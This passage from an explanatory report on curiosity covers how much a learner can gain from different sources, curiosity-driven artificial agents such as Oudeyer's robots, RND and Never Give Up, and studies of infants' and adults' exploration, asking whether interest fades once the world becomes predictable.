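The fastest growth follows a power law, with the total proportional to n^α for some α between 0 and 1. This happens when a learner can keep adding detail to its description instead of refining the same few numbers. Suppose it is learning how waiting times at a bus stop are distributed, and assumes only that the distribution is a smooth curve. It can start with a bar chart that has a few wide bars, then use more and narrower bars as data come in. In the case Bialek and colleagues worked out, the number of bars grows in proportion to √n, and so does the total gain. If the total is exactly √n nats, a million observations provide 1,000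 nats, compared with 6.5 from the coin. The millionth observation adds 0.0005 nats, a thousand times as much as the millionth flip.

They demonstrated all three with simulated chains of a billion spins, which are tiny magnets that point up or down. In the first chain, each spin tended to line up with its neighbour with a strength that never changed, and predictive information stayed constant. In the second, the strength changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins, so an observer looking at a stretch of the chain had one number to learn, and predictive information grew logarithmically. In the third, distant spins also influenced one another. An observer could detect weaker and weaker influences in longer stretches, and predictive information grew as a power law.

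English text seems to be in the power-law class. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, a shorter paper on the same theory, finds this pattern in Claude Shannon's experiment on how well readers can guess the next letter, and in later analyses of large collections of text. This evidence is about what people write, and it may be harder or easier to run out of things to learn about people themselves.

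In all three classes, the gain per observation tends to zero. Bialek and colleagues show that this holds for any source whose statistics stay the same over time, because its predictive information always grows more slowly than the number of observations. A shrinking share of what the learner observes is therefore useful for prediction. After 1,000 flips of the coin, for instance, it has gained about 3 nats and observed about 500 nats of noise.

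A source rich enough that the gain never falls would be noise to the learner. As α approaches 1, the learner needs nearly as many bars as it has observations, and its chart no longer helps it predict the next observation.

### How the decline can reverse

A learner can regain interest in a source that changes. Suppose someone swaps the coin for a new one of random bias every 1,000 flips, and the learner knows when this happens. It can expect to gain about 3 nats of information on each coin, an average of 0.003 nats per flip for as long as the swaps continue. If the swaps come every 100 flips, the average is 0.019. Faster change provides more to learn only up to a point. If every flip used a new coin, the learner would see only noise, because no flip would help to predict the next.

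What it learned about the old coins doesn't help it predict the new ones, so its useful knowledge doesn't keep growing. The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues would therefore eventually lose interest even in the swapped coins. It tries to learn which rule its world follows. Once it was sure that the rule was "a new random coin every 1,000 flips", the environments still on its list would make the same predictions, and another new coin would give it no more information about the rule. Change keeps a learner interested only if the learner cares about the particular coin or doesn't yet know the rule behind the changes.

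The possibility of change can also bring a learner back to an object it has left. Suppose the learner has fully understood the object but estimates a 1% chance each day that someone will replace it. After one day away, it can expect to gain 0.08 bits of information from a glance. After 30 days it can expect 0.83 bits, because it is much less sure what it will find. A learner that assumed the world was fixed would expect to learn nothing from another look, so it might never notice a replacement.

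More computing power can also revive interest, even if the source stays the same. The calculations so far assume that a learner immediately works out everything that follows from what it has seen. A real learner can't do this, so it may miss structure that is already in its data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for what such a learner can extract. They consider all programs P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

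length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode X using P

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure a learner with that time limit can find. The remaining bits look random to that learner.

The output of a good pseudorandom generator, such as the digit-producing device in Looks's example, has almost no epiplexity. Someone with realistic computing power and no access to the seed can learn no more from it than from static, assuming the generator is secure.

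Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by measuring how much language models' prediction errors fell during training. This is essentially learning progress added up over training. Data with a simple pattern score low because the errors fall at once and then stay flat, and random data score low because the errors never fall.

Researchers tested this on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is black or white and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Models were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They soon made perfect predictions for rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, they kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally short, and a program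 could carry out any of them exactly.

In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues ran the rule for only four steps but hid some of the starting cells. The models could learn to work out what the hidden cells might be, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number hidden. A learner with enough computing power to work out three hidden cells but not ten might find structure in the first case and only noise in the second.

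Epiplexity usually grows with computing power, so a source that seemed exhausted can become interesting again to a more powerful learner. But more computing power can also make epiplexity fall. When Finzi and colleagues let some models work through rule 54 one step at a time, those models did worse than the others until they had enough computing power to simulate all the steps. Beyond that point, the best model suddenly became much simpler, probably because it had learned the rule itself and no longer needed information about the moving shapes.

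Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual. In principle, a learner could replace everything it knew about the natural world with a simulation of the basic laws of physics, but they expect that to need more computing power than any physical system could have. For data such as language, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure. They also calculated how much structure a model could extract from a dataset if computing power were unlimited. If prediction error falls with the amount of training data D in proportion to D^(−β), as it roughly does for language models, the extractable structure again grows as a power law, in proportion to D^(1−β). With β = 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would contain about five times as much structure, so each additional word would add less.

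In the table, n is the number of observations so far.

| Source | Gain per observation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| One of K equally likely hypotheses | Falls to zero | At most log₂ K bits |
| Static that the learner knows to be noise | Zero | Nothing further |
| Regular cycle | Zero once the learner knows the cycle and its timing | Finite |
| Coin of unknown bias | About 1/(2n) nats | About ½ ln n nats, without limit |
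| Fixed rule with d unknown parameters | About d/(2n) nats | About (d/2) ln n nats, without limit |
| Smooth curve of unknown shape | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to √n, without limit |
| New coin every 1,000 flips, for a learner that cares about each coin | Falls, then recovers at each swap; about 0.003 nats on average | Proportional to n, while the swaps continue |
| Pseudorandom digits, for a learner without the seed | Almost zero | Almost nothing |

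## What do curious artificial agents do once they can predict their world?

Most curious agents turn to something else once they can predict their world. In experiments, agents rewarded for learning progress left an activity when their errors on it stopped falling. Agents rewarded for prediction error lost interest in whatever they could predict accurately, but they sometimes got stuck on noise. Some researchers designed their agents to keep earning reward for visiting familiar places.

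The experiments from 2007 to 2022 are dated by AI standards, and they used small agents in toy worlds or old video games. They are still useful here because the researchers often switched off every reward except curiosity, so the agents' behaviour shows what curiosity does on its own.

### A robot that follows its own progress

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built robots whose only reward was learning progress. Before each action, the robot predicted what its sensors would read afterwards, then recorded its error. The difficulty is deciding which errors to compare. If a robot stops trying to grip a ball and starts looking at a blank wall, its errors will fall because walls are easy to predict, not because it has learned anything.

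The robot therefore compares errors only within one kind of situation, which Oudeyer and colleagues call a region. At first, all its experience belongs to a single region. When a region contains more than a set number of examples, the program splits it in two. It looks for the sensor reading or motor setting that best divides the examples into two groups with similar outcomes inside each group. Every region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. To measure progress, the robot averages roughly its last 25 errors in the region and compares the result with the same average 15 examples earlier:

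progress = earlier average error − latest average error

The robot usually chooses an action from the region with the greatest recent progress. When errors in a region level off, whether near zero or still high, progress there falls to zero and the robot goes elsewhere. It also takes some actions at random, which lets it discover progress in regions it has neglected.

In a first test, run in simulation, a wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that reacted to sound. Depending on the pitch of the robot's sound, the toy moved about at random, stood still, or jumped to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy, and had no information about the three ranges of pitch. For about 250 steps it made all kinds of sounds. Then it concentrated on those that brought the toy to it, which kept the distance almost always at zero. Once it could predict that distance almost perfectly, it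 switched to the sounds that stopped the toy, and learned how its own wheel speeds changed the distance. It seldom made the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose its actions at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. In the run they describe in detail, it began with random actions and then went through these stages:

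1. It only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It swung its leg without looking at anything in particular.
4. It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy came into view and disappeared.
5. It bit the right toy, and often succeeded.
6. It hit the other toy, and often succeeded.

A run on the real robot took hours, so the team trained a simulator on several thousand of its actions and ran 200 more experiments there. In 34% of the runs, the robot went through the whole sequence, from looking, to unsuccessful biting and hitting, to successful biting and hitting. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of successful hitting.

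The robot leaves an activity whenever another region offers more progress, so it may not have mastered the activity when a stage ends. Interest could also return. In the run described in detail, the robot had a second period of biting the toy before it moved on to hitting.

### Agents rewarded for their mistakes

Learning progress was hard to measure for agents that see the world as images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They went back to rewarding prediction errors, as Schmidhuber had done in 1990, and tried to keep noise out of what the agent had to predict.

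Their example of such noise is leaves moving in a breeze, which could keep an agent curious forever. To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues trained a neural network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network learns to describe each image by a set of numbers, called features, that help with this task. The leaves don't help, so the features need not include them. A second network then predicts the features of the next image, and the agent's reward is

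reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η (eta) sets the size of the reward and the double bars measure distance. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include whatever the agent can control or be affected by, such as a car with another driver, and nothing else. An AI with this sort of curiosity might ignore people who had no effect on it, however much it could have learned from them.

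In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried this reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got no reward for scoring points and no signal that a game was over. Agents that used the same features as Pathak and colleagues still outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

The curious agents also learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it. Losing sends the player back to the start of the game, which the agent has seen many times and can predict. For such an agent, death is something "to be avoided only if it is boring". In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, and losing restores the full wall. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies became so long that they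 broke the program running the game.

These agents come close to a small example of interest-based protection. They kept a game going because it was harder to predict than a new one. Once it was no longer harder to predict, their reward gave them no reason to continue it.

### The noisy television

Agents rewarded for prediction errors are drawn to static and other random sources, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television into a maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the room farthest from the start. The agent could switch the television to a random channel. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, though in long runs some eventually reached the goal consistently. However, these agents had a goal to draw them away from the television, which an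 agent rewarded only for prediction error would not have.

Three of the same researchers tried another way to keep chance out of the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did not ask the agent to predict what would happen next. They gave it a second neural network with random weights that never change. This target network turns each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing, but the same image always produces the same list. The agent trains a predictor to imitate it, and receives a bonus for the predictor's error:

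bonus = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

The answer is deterministic, so the predictor can in principle learn it. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on images like those they have trained on, so the bonus for visiting a room shrinks with each visit and is close to zero once the predictor has seen enough similar images.

The researchers tested this bonus mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles and finds points only rarely. They compared it with a bonus for errors about the next image and with ordinary training on the game's score. These are average final scores in three of the games they used:

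| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Game score and errors about the next image | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| Game score and random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image did worst in Montezuma's Revenge because randomness in the game kept rewarding it, as a noisy television would. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway therefore couldn't know whether its next step would take it through. By the end of training, the agent was going back and forth between two rooms.

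### When the bonus runs out

With random network distillation, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier methods that didn't use human demonstrations or special access to the game's internal state had found about half.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. Their scores rose at first because the game gives points for keys, which they needed to open doors to new rooms. The scores did not stay high, because the agents had no incentive to keep picking up objects once doing so had become repetitive. This is direct evidence that an agent with no other reward can stop pursuing familiar things, even when they are still worth points in the game.

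A bonus that fades can help an agent explore. It draws the agent into a new room, and by the time it fades, the agent may have discovered the next one. But the agent has to use each bonus while it lasts, and it has trouble with plans that are rewarded only much later. To finish the first level, a player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of opening doors that are easier to reach. The agent rarely did this because the bonus was too small to make up for the immediate points it would lose by waiting.

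The bonus could also last longer in places that were dangerous to reach. Once agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed rare in the agents' experience because they were hard to get into. The agents' remaining interest may have depended more on rarity than on how much there was to understand.

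An agent can also become familiar with a place without understanding it. It may have seen a corridor so often that it earns no novelty bonus there, without ever having tried the locked door at the end. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) called it a "fundamental limitation" of such bonuses that once a place has lost its novelty, the agent has no encouragement to go back, even if it could learn something new there.

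### Making familiar places interesting again

Badia and colleagues solved this by making part of the agent's memory temporary. Their agent plays in episodes, each of which is one run of the game. At the start of an episode, a special memory is empty. The agent adds each place it visits, and gets a bonus of roughly

bonus = m · 1/√n

for its nth visit to a place in that episode. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth a tenth. When a new episode begins, n starts again from 1, even if the agent has been to the place thousands of times before.

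The multiplier m depends on long-term novelty, which the agent measures by random network distillation. The multiplier ranges from 1 to 5 and is higher for less familiar places, so growing familiarity can reduce a place's bonus by at most four-fifths.

The agent also needs to recognize a place when it sees it again. Badia and colleagues used features that help work out which action the agent had taken, as Pathak and colleagues had done. They showed why such features are needed with a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An agent that treated each new picture as a new place could collect bonuses without exploring the maze.

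The full agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, an Atari game in which random network distillation had scored −3 and the average human 6,464. No earlier algorithm had scored above zero in the game without human demonstrations or hand-made features.

The new bonus never disappears, so it would always distract the agent from its task. Badia and colleagues therefore trained a family of behaviours that gave the bonus different weights, including zero. After training, they could turn off the agent's curiosity by using the behaviour with a weight of zero.

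Designers can therefore make an agent's interest in a place last even when it has nothing left to learn there. The agent would return to an empty corridor it could predict perfectly, just because it had not been there since the episode began. An AI with this sort of bonus might keep visiting humans it fully understood, but it would have the same reason to visit the corridor, and its designers could remove that reason by setting the bonus's weight to zero.

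### Curiosity that stops at the answer

Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, think an agent's interest should fade. They object that an intrinsic reward encourages an agent to return to the situation that earned it. A curious person looks for a different situation that answers the question. For example, someone who sees part of a word on a mug turns the mug round instead of staring at the same side.

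One small artificial agent moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Visiting the centre square makes it curious about a target, which the program picks at random from nine squares near the top. The agent goes straight to the target, and its curiosity ends when it arrives. It never receives any reward from the grid.

The agent uses two sets of values to choose its moves. The temporary value V_curious leads it to the target, where it is zero. It is negative elsewhere, and the program resets it to zero everywhere when the agent arrives. The lasting value V records which squares the agent prefers in general. After each step from square x to square x′, the agent adjusts V(x) in proportion to

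R + γ · V(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)]

where R is the reward, which is always zero, and γ (gamma) sets how much the future counts. Subtracting a negative V_curious adds value, so the agent comes to prefer squares where it has been curious. The target gains little, because V_curious is zero there.

In 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the centre, where the agent's questions arose, gained the most value. The agent returned to it more and more directly. The squares that had satisfied its curiosity gained little value.

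The researchers programmed the centre to provide a new question on every visit, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the questions run out. The update rule suggests that V_curious would then stay at zero. As long as γ is less than 1, the lasting values would shrink towards zero as the agent kept moving around the grid, and its preference for the centre would disappear.

In their longer paper, Ady and colleagues distinguish satisfying curiosity about one question from feeling that you understand a whole topic. An AI designed on their principles could therefore stay interested in humans as it answered questions about them, for as long as new ones kept arising. Their agent doesn't yet demonstrate this, because it doesn't recognize for itself what it doesn't know. The program determines when it becomes curious and gives it the location of the answer.

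### Learning progress in language-model agents

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used learning progress to choose goals for an agent built on a small language model (248 million parameters). They trained it in a text game called Little-Zoo, where it receives instructions such as to pick up an object, grow a plant or raise an animal. Plants need water, herbivores need plants, and carnivores need herbivores. Of the roughly 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because a necessary object was missing, and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore.

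Testing the agent on every goal again and again would have taken too long. Gaven and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success at any goal, and kept older versions of this estimator. The agent's interest in a goal g is

interest(g) = |estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

The estimator treats goals with similar meanings alike, so practice with one animal also changes its estimates for others. An impossible goal has a success rate of zero both before and after practice, and a mastered one stays near 100%, so neither attracts the agent. But interest depends on the absolute value of the change, so a loss counts as much as a gain. If the agent's success at a mastered goal fell from 95% to 70%, its interest would be 0.25, and it would tend to practise that goal again.

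The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, choosing goals mostly by interest and partly at random. It reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. Only one other method did, and it learned faster, but it relied on experts to sort the goals into groups beforehand.

At one point in training, the agent had mastered picking up objects and growing plants but still had all the animals to learn about. Its estimated learning progress was zero on every goal. Gaven and colleagues then replaced all the goals with unfamiliar ones of the same kinds. The agent could not use learning progress to choose what to try next, so it had to find a learnable goal by chance. An AI that was no longer making progress in understanding humans might likewise still have a great deal to learn about them.

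MAGELLAN measures improvement at tasks rather than at predicting the world, and people chose its list of goals. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalizing from a small model in a controlled game.

### Is a language model curious if it gives varied answers?

Some researchers have given language models a bonus for novelty instead of learning progress. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. With ordinary training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 45.6% on five sets of mathematics problems. A method that used random network distillation to train a separate explorer raised this to 48.9%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary training with four times as many steps. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the ordinary reward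 made the results worse.

Another version of the bonus compared each correct solution with the 4,096 most recent correct ones, and gave more reward the further the solution was from the 16 most similar. This encourages the model to solve problems in different ways, but it doesn't measure whether the model is getting better at predicting anything.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, co-authored by Schmidhuber, argues that researchers should not call variety in a language model's samples curiosity. A trained language model is a fixed rule that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Asking for more varied samples changes the model's output but not the rule.

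The paper sets four requirements for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and improve those predictions as it observes more. It must choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it learns after the original observations have left its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also decide for itself what to investigate.

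Suppose an agent is studying a new material. It could think up many varied hypotheses, test them in any order and keep notes on the failures. That is random exploration by these requirements. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

Language models do learn from their context, in that their predictions often improve as a conversation or a series of observations gets longer. According to the paper, this could meet the first two requirements. But the model doesn't normally choose its actions to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the text leaves its context window. Elmoznino and colleagues trained an agent to choose observations that would help a fixed language model learn from context, but this worked only when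 the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so its effects can last. But this normally happens during training, before people use the model. It doesn't let the model revise its predictions in the middle of a task and use them to choose its next action.

WorldLLM, an experimental system, keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them after seeing what happens, and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Another system, AutoDiscovery, measures a language model's stated confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The size of the change guides the search for further hypotheses, much as information gain would. The search record stores the results, but the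 model itself doesn't change.

Some current systems built around language models, such as MAGELLAN, have an interest that depends on what they learn. In each case, researchers deliberately added a signal that links interest to learning. Ordinary language-model agents act on their instructions and task rewards, and researchers have not shown that they have such a signal. Such an agent would not take an interest in humans, in this report's sense, merely because it knew a lot about them.

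A large network might compute something like curiosity internally even if nobody designed it to. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* therefore proposes tests of behaviour. In one test, researchers offer the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task, but one would teach it more. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and should lose that preference if researchers remove the signal behind it. Researchers could also repeat the test as the agent learns about one subject to see whether its preference for that subject fades.

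## Do people and animals turn away from what they can predict?

People and animals usually turn away from what they can predict, but less consistently than theories of curiosity suggest. Infants look away from a screen once they have little left to learn from it, and many adults leave a game when they stop improving at it. But in one experiment, adults who were free to choose what to play spent the most time on the easiest game. In another, some people kept going through random pictures after they had found the best prize available.

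### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in the response to a harmless stimulus that keeps repeating. Birds that flee from a scarecrow on the first day may be sitting on it by the end of the week. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when touched, but less and less if the touches continue. An animal that has habituated to one stimulus still responds strongly to a different one, which a tired animal would not do.

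Developmental psychologists use habituation to study babies who can't yet talk. They show a baby the same picture until the baby looks at it only briefly, and then show a new one. If the baby looks longer at the new picture, the baby must have noticed a difference and remembered something about the old one.

Habituation fits the idea that interest ends with mastery, but an animal can habituate without being curious. A sea slug that ignores a harmless touch saves effort, whether or not it gets any reward for learning. In babies, habituation and curiosity also seem partly separate. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research linked how quickly infants habituate to how fast they process information, but not to how closely their attention follows what they can learn. A better test of curiosity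 is to vary how much there is to learn and see whether attention follows.

### Too simple and too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured how predictable each event in a cartoon was and recorded when infants looked away. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven to eight months watched a patterned screen rise and fall, revealing whether there was a toy behind it. The toy was always there the first time. After that, it appeared with a probability that was fixed within each cartoon but ranged from 0 to 1 across the 42 cartoons. Each cartoon ended when the infant had looked away for one second.

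The researchers calculated predictability with an ideal learner that counts what it has seen, like the learner with the coin of unknown bias. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, this learner gives it an 11/12 probability of appearing again. Another appearance then has a prediction error of about 0.13 bits, and an empty space has an error of 3.6 bits.

Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when the ideal learner had given the event a probability of about 42%, or about 1.25 bits of surprise.

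The effect was small in this experiment. Kidd and colleagues squared each event's distance from average predictability, in either direction. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure made infants about 5% more likely to look away, which was only just statistically significant. The effect was clearer in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different object popping out of each. When the ideal learner's predictions also depended on which object had appeared just before, the same increase made infants about 43% more likely to look away.

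Infants' boredom with predictable events fits most theories of curiosity. Their dislike of very surprising events counts against the idea that they simply seek prediction errors, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that they seek information gain either. After the toy has appeared ten times, the ideal learner gains about 0.55 bits of information about how often it appears from seeing an empty space, but only 0.005 bits from seeing the toy again. An infant seeking information should therefore keep watching after the surprise.

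Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants may take a very surprising event as a sign that they can't learn the sequence, or that remembering it would take too much effort. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers measured how surprising the events were, not how much the infants learned from them.

### Do infants follow information?

In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues directly compared surprise with information gain. De Boer and colleagues, who reused the task in their own study, describe it. Eight-month-old infants watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen, vanish, and reappear in one of four places. Each sequence had up to 15 such trials, and the shape reappeared in one particular place on 100%, 80% or 60% of them, depending on the sequence. If the infant looked away for more than a second, the sequence stopped.

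An infant who has no idea where the shape will go should give each of the four corners a probability of 25%. If the shape then appears at the top left, the infant might raise that corner to 40% and lower the others to 20% each. The surprise is 2 bits, but the infant's predictions change by only about 0.08 bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *How Infants are master learners*, from the Donders Institute, where the researchers worked, a learner who is already almost certain of the most common corner learns almost nothing when the shape appears in another.

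Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did. They tended to look away once the shapes stopped providing new information.

De Boer and colleagues combined data from this study with data from additional infants, giving usable results for 60 children. The infants looked longer at a shape when it provided more information, but surprise had no detectable effect. They also looked at the shape about 180 milliseconds sooner when it appeared in the likely place, so they had learned something about the sequence. This is some of the most direct evidence that infants' interest fades as they learn. However, many of the infants had also taken part in the 2020 study, so the result is not an independent replication. Unlike in the 2020 study, infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable, even after the researchers accounted for information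 gain.

Older children show a similar pattern when they can choose for themselves. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, gave 102 four-year-olds a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The characters followed patterns the children could learn, though not perfectly, and the children could switch to another character whenever they wanted. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress.

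### What a long look means

An infant who looks at a picture for a long time may be interested in it, or may be taking a long time to make sense of it. According to an influential model by the psychologists Hunter and Ames, infants prefer a familiar picture to a new one until they have finished taking in the familiar one, and then they prefer the new one. The model is consistent with the idea that mastery ends interest, but it is hard to test because a researcher can explain either preference afterwards by deciding that the infants had or hadn't finished taking in the familiar picture.

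The *ManyBabies 5* project aims to test the model with data pooled from many laboratories. The team wrote its plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Lancaster University lists its part of the project as running from May 2025 to August 2026.

A large sample can show whether the switch from familiar to new is real, but not what a long look means. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) looked back on ten years of ManyBabies projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They concluded that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that testing more babies can't overcome alone.

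Infants also look away because they are tired or because something else in the room catches their attention. In the second experiment by Kidd and colleagues, infants became about 3% more likely to look away with each additional cartoon, whatever it showed. In both experiments, the researchers discarded more than a fifth of the trials because the eye tracker could not detect the infant's eyes, often because a waving arm blocked them. They could still compare predictable and unpredictable events because each infant saw many of both. Looking time is therefore more useful for comparing events than for measuring how interested an infant is in any one of them.

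De Boer and colleagues tested the children's IQ at age three and a half to find out whether differences between infants in this kind of looking reflect a lasting trait. They found no relation between IQ and how closely an infant's looking had followed information gain in the straight-line analysis they had planned in advance. They did find one with a more flexible analysis, but it came mainly from the most curious third of the sample, only 20 children. This is weak evidence that the looking measure identifies infants who are generally more curious.

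### Adults with four games to choose from

Adults can choose what to work on and report how they feel about it, so researchers don't have to rely on tracking their gaze. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game about feeding monsters. On each turn, the player chose one of four monster families, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

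In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined what they ate. The next family had a second feature that didn't affect what they ate. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the program chose the food at random every time, so nobody could learn to predict it.

Everyone tried each family 15 times and then had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. All the players received the same dollar however well they did. The players divided their free turns as follows:

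| Family | Players told to learn | Players with no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19% | 21% |
| Two features combined | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

Neither group behaved like an ideal learner. Players with no goal spent the most time on the family that was easiest to predict. Those told to learn spent the most time on the one they could never predict, perhaps because they kept looking for a rule. Even so, 52 of the 186 players with no goal and 88 of the 196 told to learn mastered all three learnable families, meaning they got at least 13 of 15 consecutive guesses right in each. The 52 players who mastered them without a goal spent more of their time on the two harder families than the rest of their group did.

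### Success and progress

A player who leaves an easy family might be avoiding success or looking for progress. Ten and colleagues separated these by calculating two numbers for each family after every turn. Success was the share of the last 15 guesses that were right. Progress was the difference between the share right in the first ten of those guesses and the share right in the last nine, ignoring whether it went up or down. They then assumed that the appeal of a family was

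appeal = w₁ · success + w₂ · progress

and found the weights w₁ and w₂ that best explained each player's choices.

Suppose a player has guessed right 10 times out of 15 in each of two families. In the first, the right guesses are spread evenly, so progress is close to zero. In the second, the player got one of the first six right and then all of the last nine, so progress is 0.5. If the player keeps choosing the second family, only the weight on progress can explain it, because success is the same in both.

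The model with both numbers fit the choices of 264 of 365 players better than a model with only one of them. The researchers left out 17 players who hadn't mastered any family. The model with both numbers was better for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of those with no goal. The average weight on success was positive for players with no goal, who preferred what they were good at, and negative for those told to learn.

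This is good evidence that people notice their own progress, but it doesn't show that the 264 people sought it, because a negative weight on progress can also improve the model. The average weight was slightly above zero in both groups, and individual weights varied widely. The measure of progress is also noisy, since someone guessing at random would show progress of about 0.14 on average just from lucky and unlucky runs.

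Ten and colleagues also compared two smaller sets of players, one whose choices mainly followed progress and one whose choices mainly avoided success. Of the players who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who avoided success. After about 80 turns, the players who avoided success increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, much as artificial agents rewarded for errors got stuck on noise.

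The players' choices also reflected more than interest. They had to complete 250 turns, so a player tired of all four families still had to pick one, and the easiest took the least effort. Some players may have enjoyed being right. Players reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have judged their interest partly by what they remembered choosing.

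### Leaving and boredom

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people explored unfamiliar environments that offered no outside reward. They tended to stay in one while their prediction errors were falling quickly, and became more likely to leave as this progress slowed. When they chose where to go next, they were drawn both to environments that looked new and to those where they could expect to make progress. Novelty therefore mattered more in choosing the next environment than in deciding when to leave.

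People may feel this loss of progress as boredom. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) proposed that boredom is a signal that helps people decide when to switch to something else. In three experiments, they varied how much useful information a task contained. People reported more boredom when there was little to learn, and those who were more bored explored more.

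If boredom works this way, being bored doesn't show that someone has mastered a task. A bored student may have understood all of the lesson or none of it.

### People who keep exploring

Novelty can keep people exploring even when they have little to gain from it. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues gave people a maze of pictures. Each picture had three discs under it, and clicking on one led to another picture. The players had to find a prize picture five times. They knew there were three prize pictures, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where they were.

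The maze had a short path to one prize, two dead ends that led back to the start, and a side area of 50 pictures with no prizes. In the side area, two of the three discs led to another of the 50 pictures at random, and the third always led back to the main path. The side area worked much like the television that distracted curious agents from their goal.

The researchers arranged the maze so that everyone would find the same prize picture every time, but its value differed between players. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc prize and had good reason to look for a better one. Another 17 found the 4-franc prize and could not earn more by exploring.

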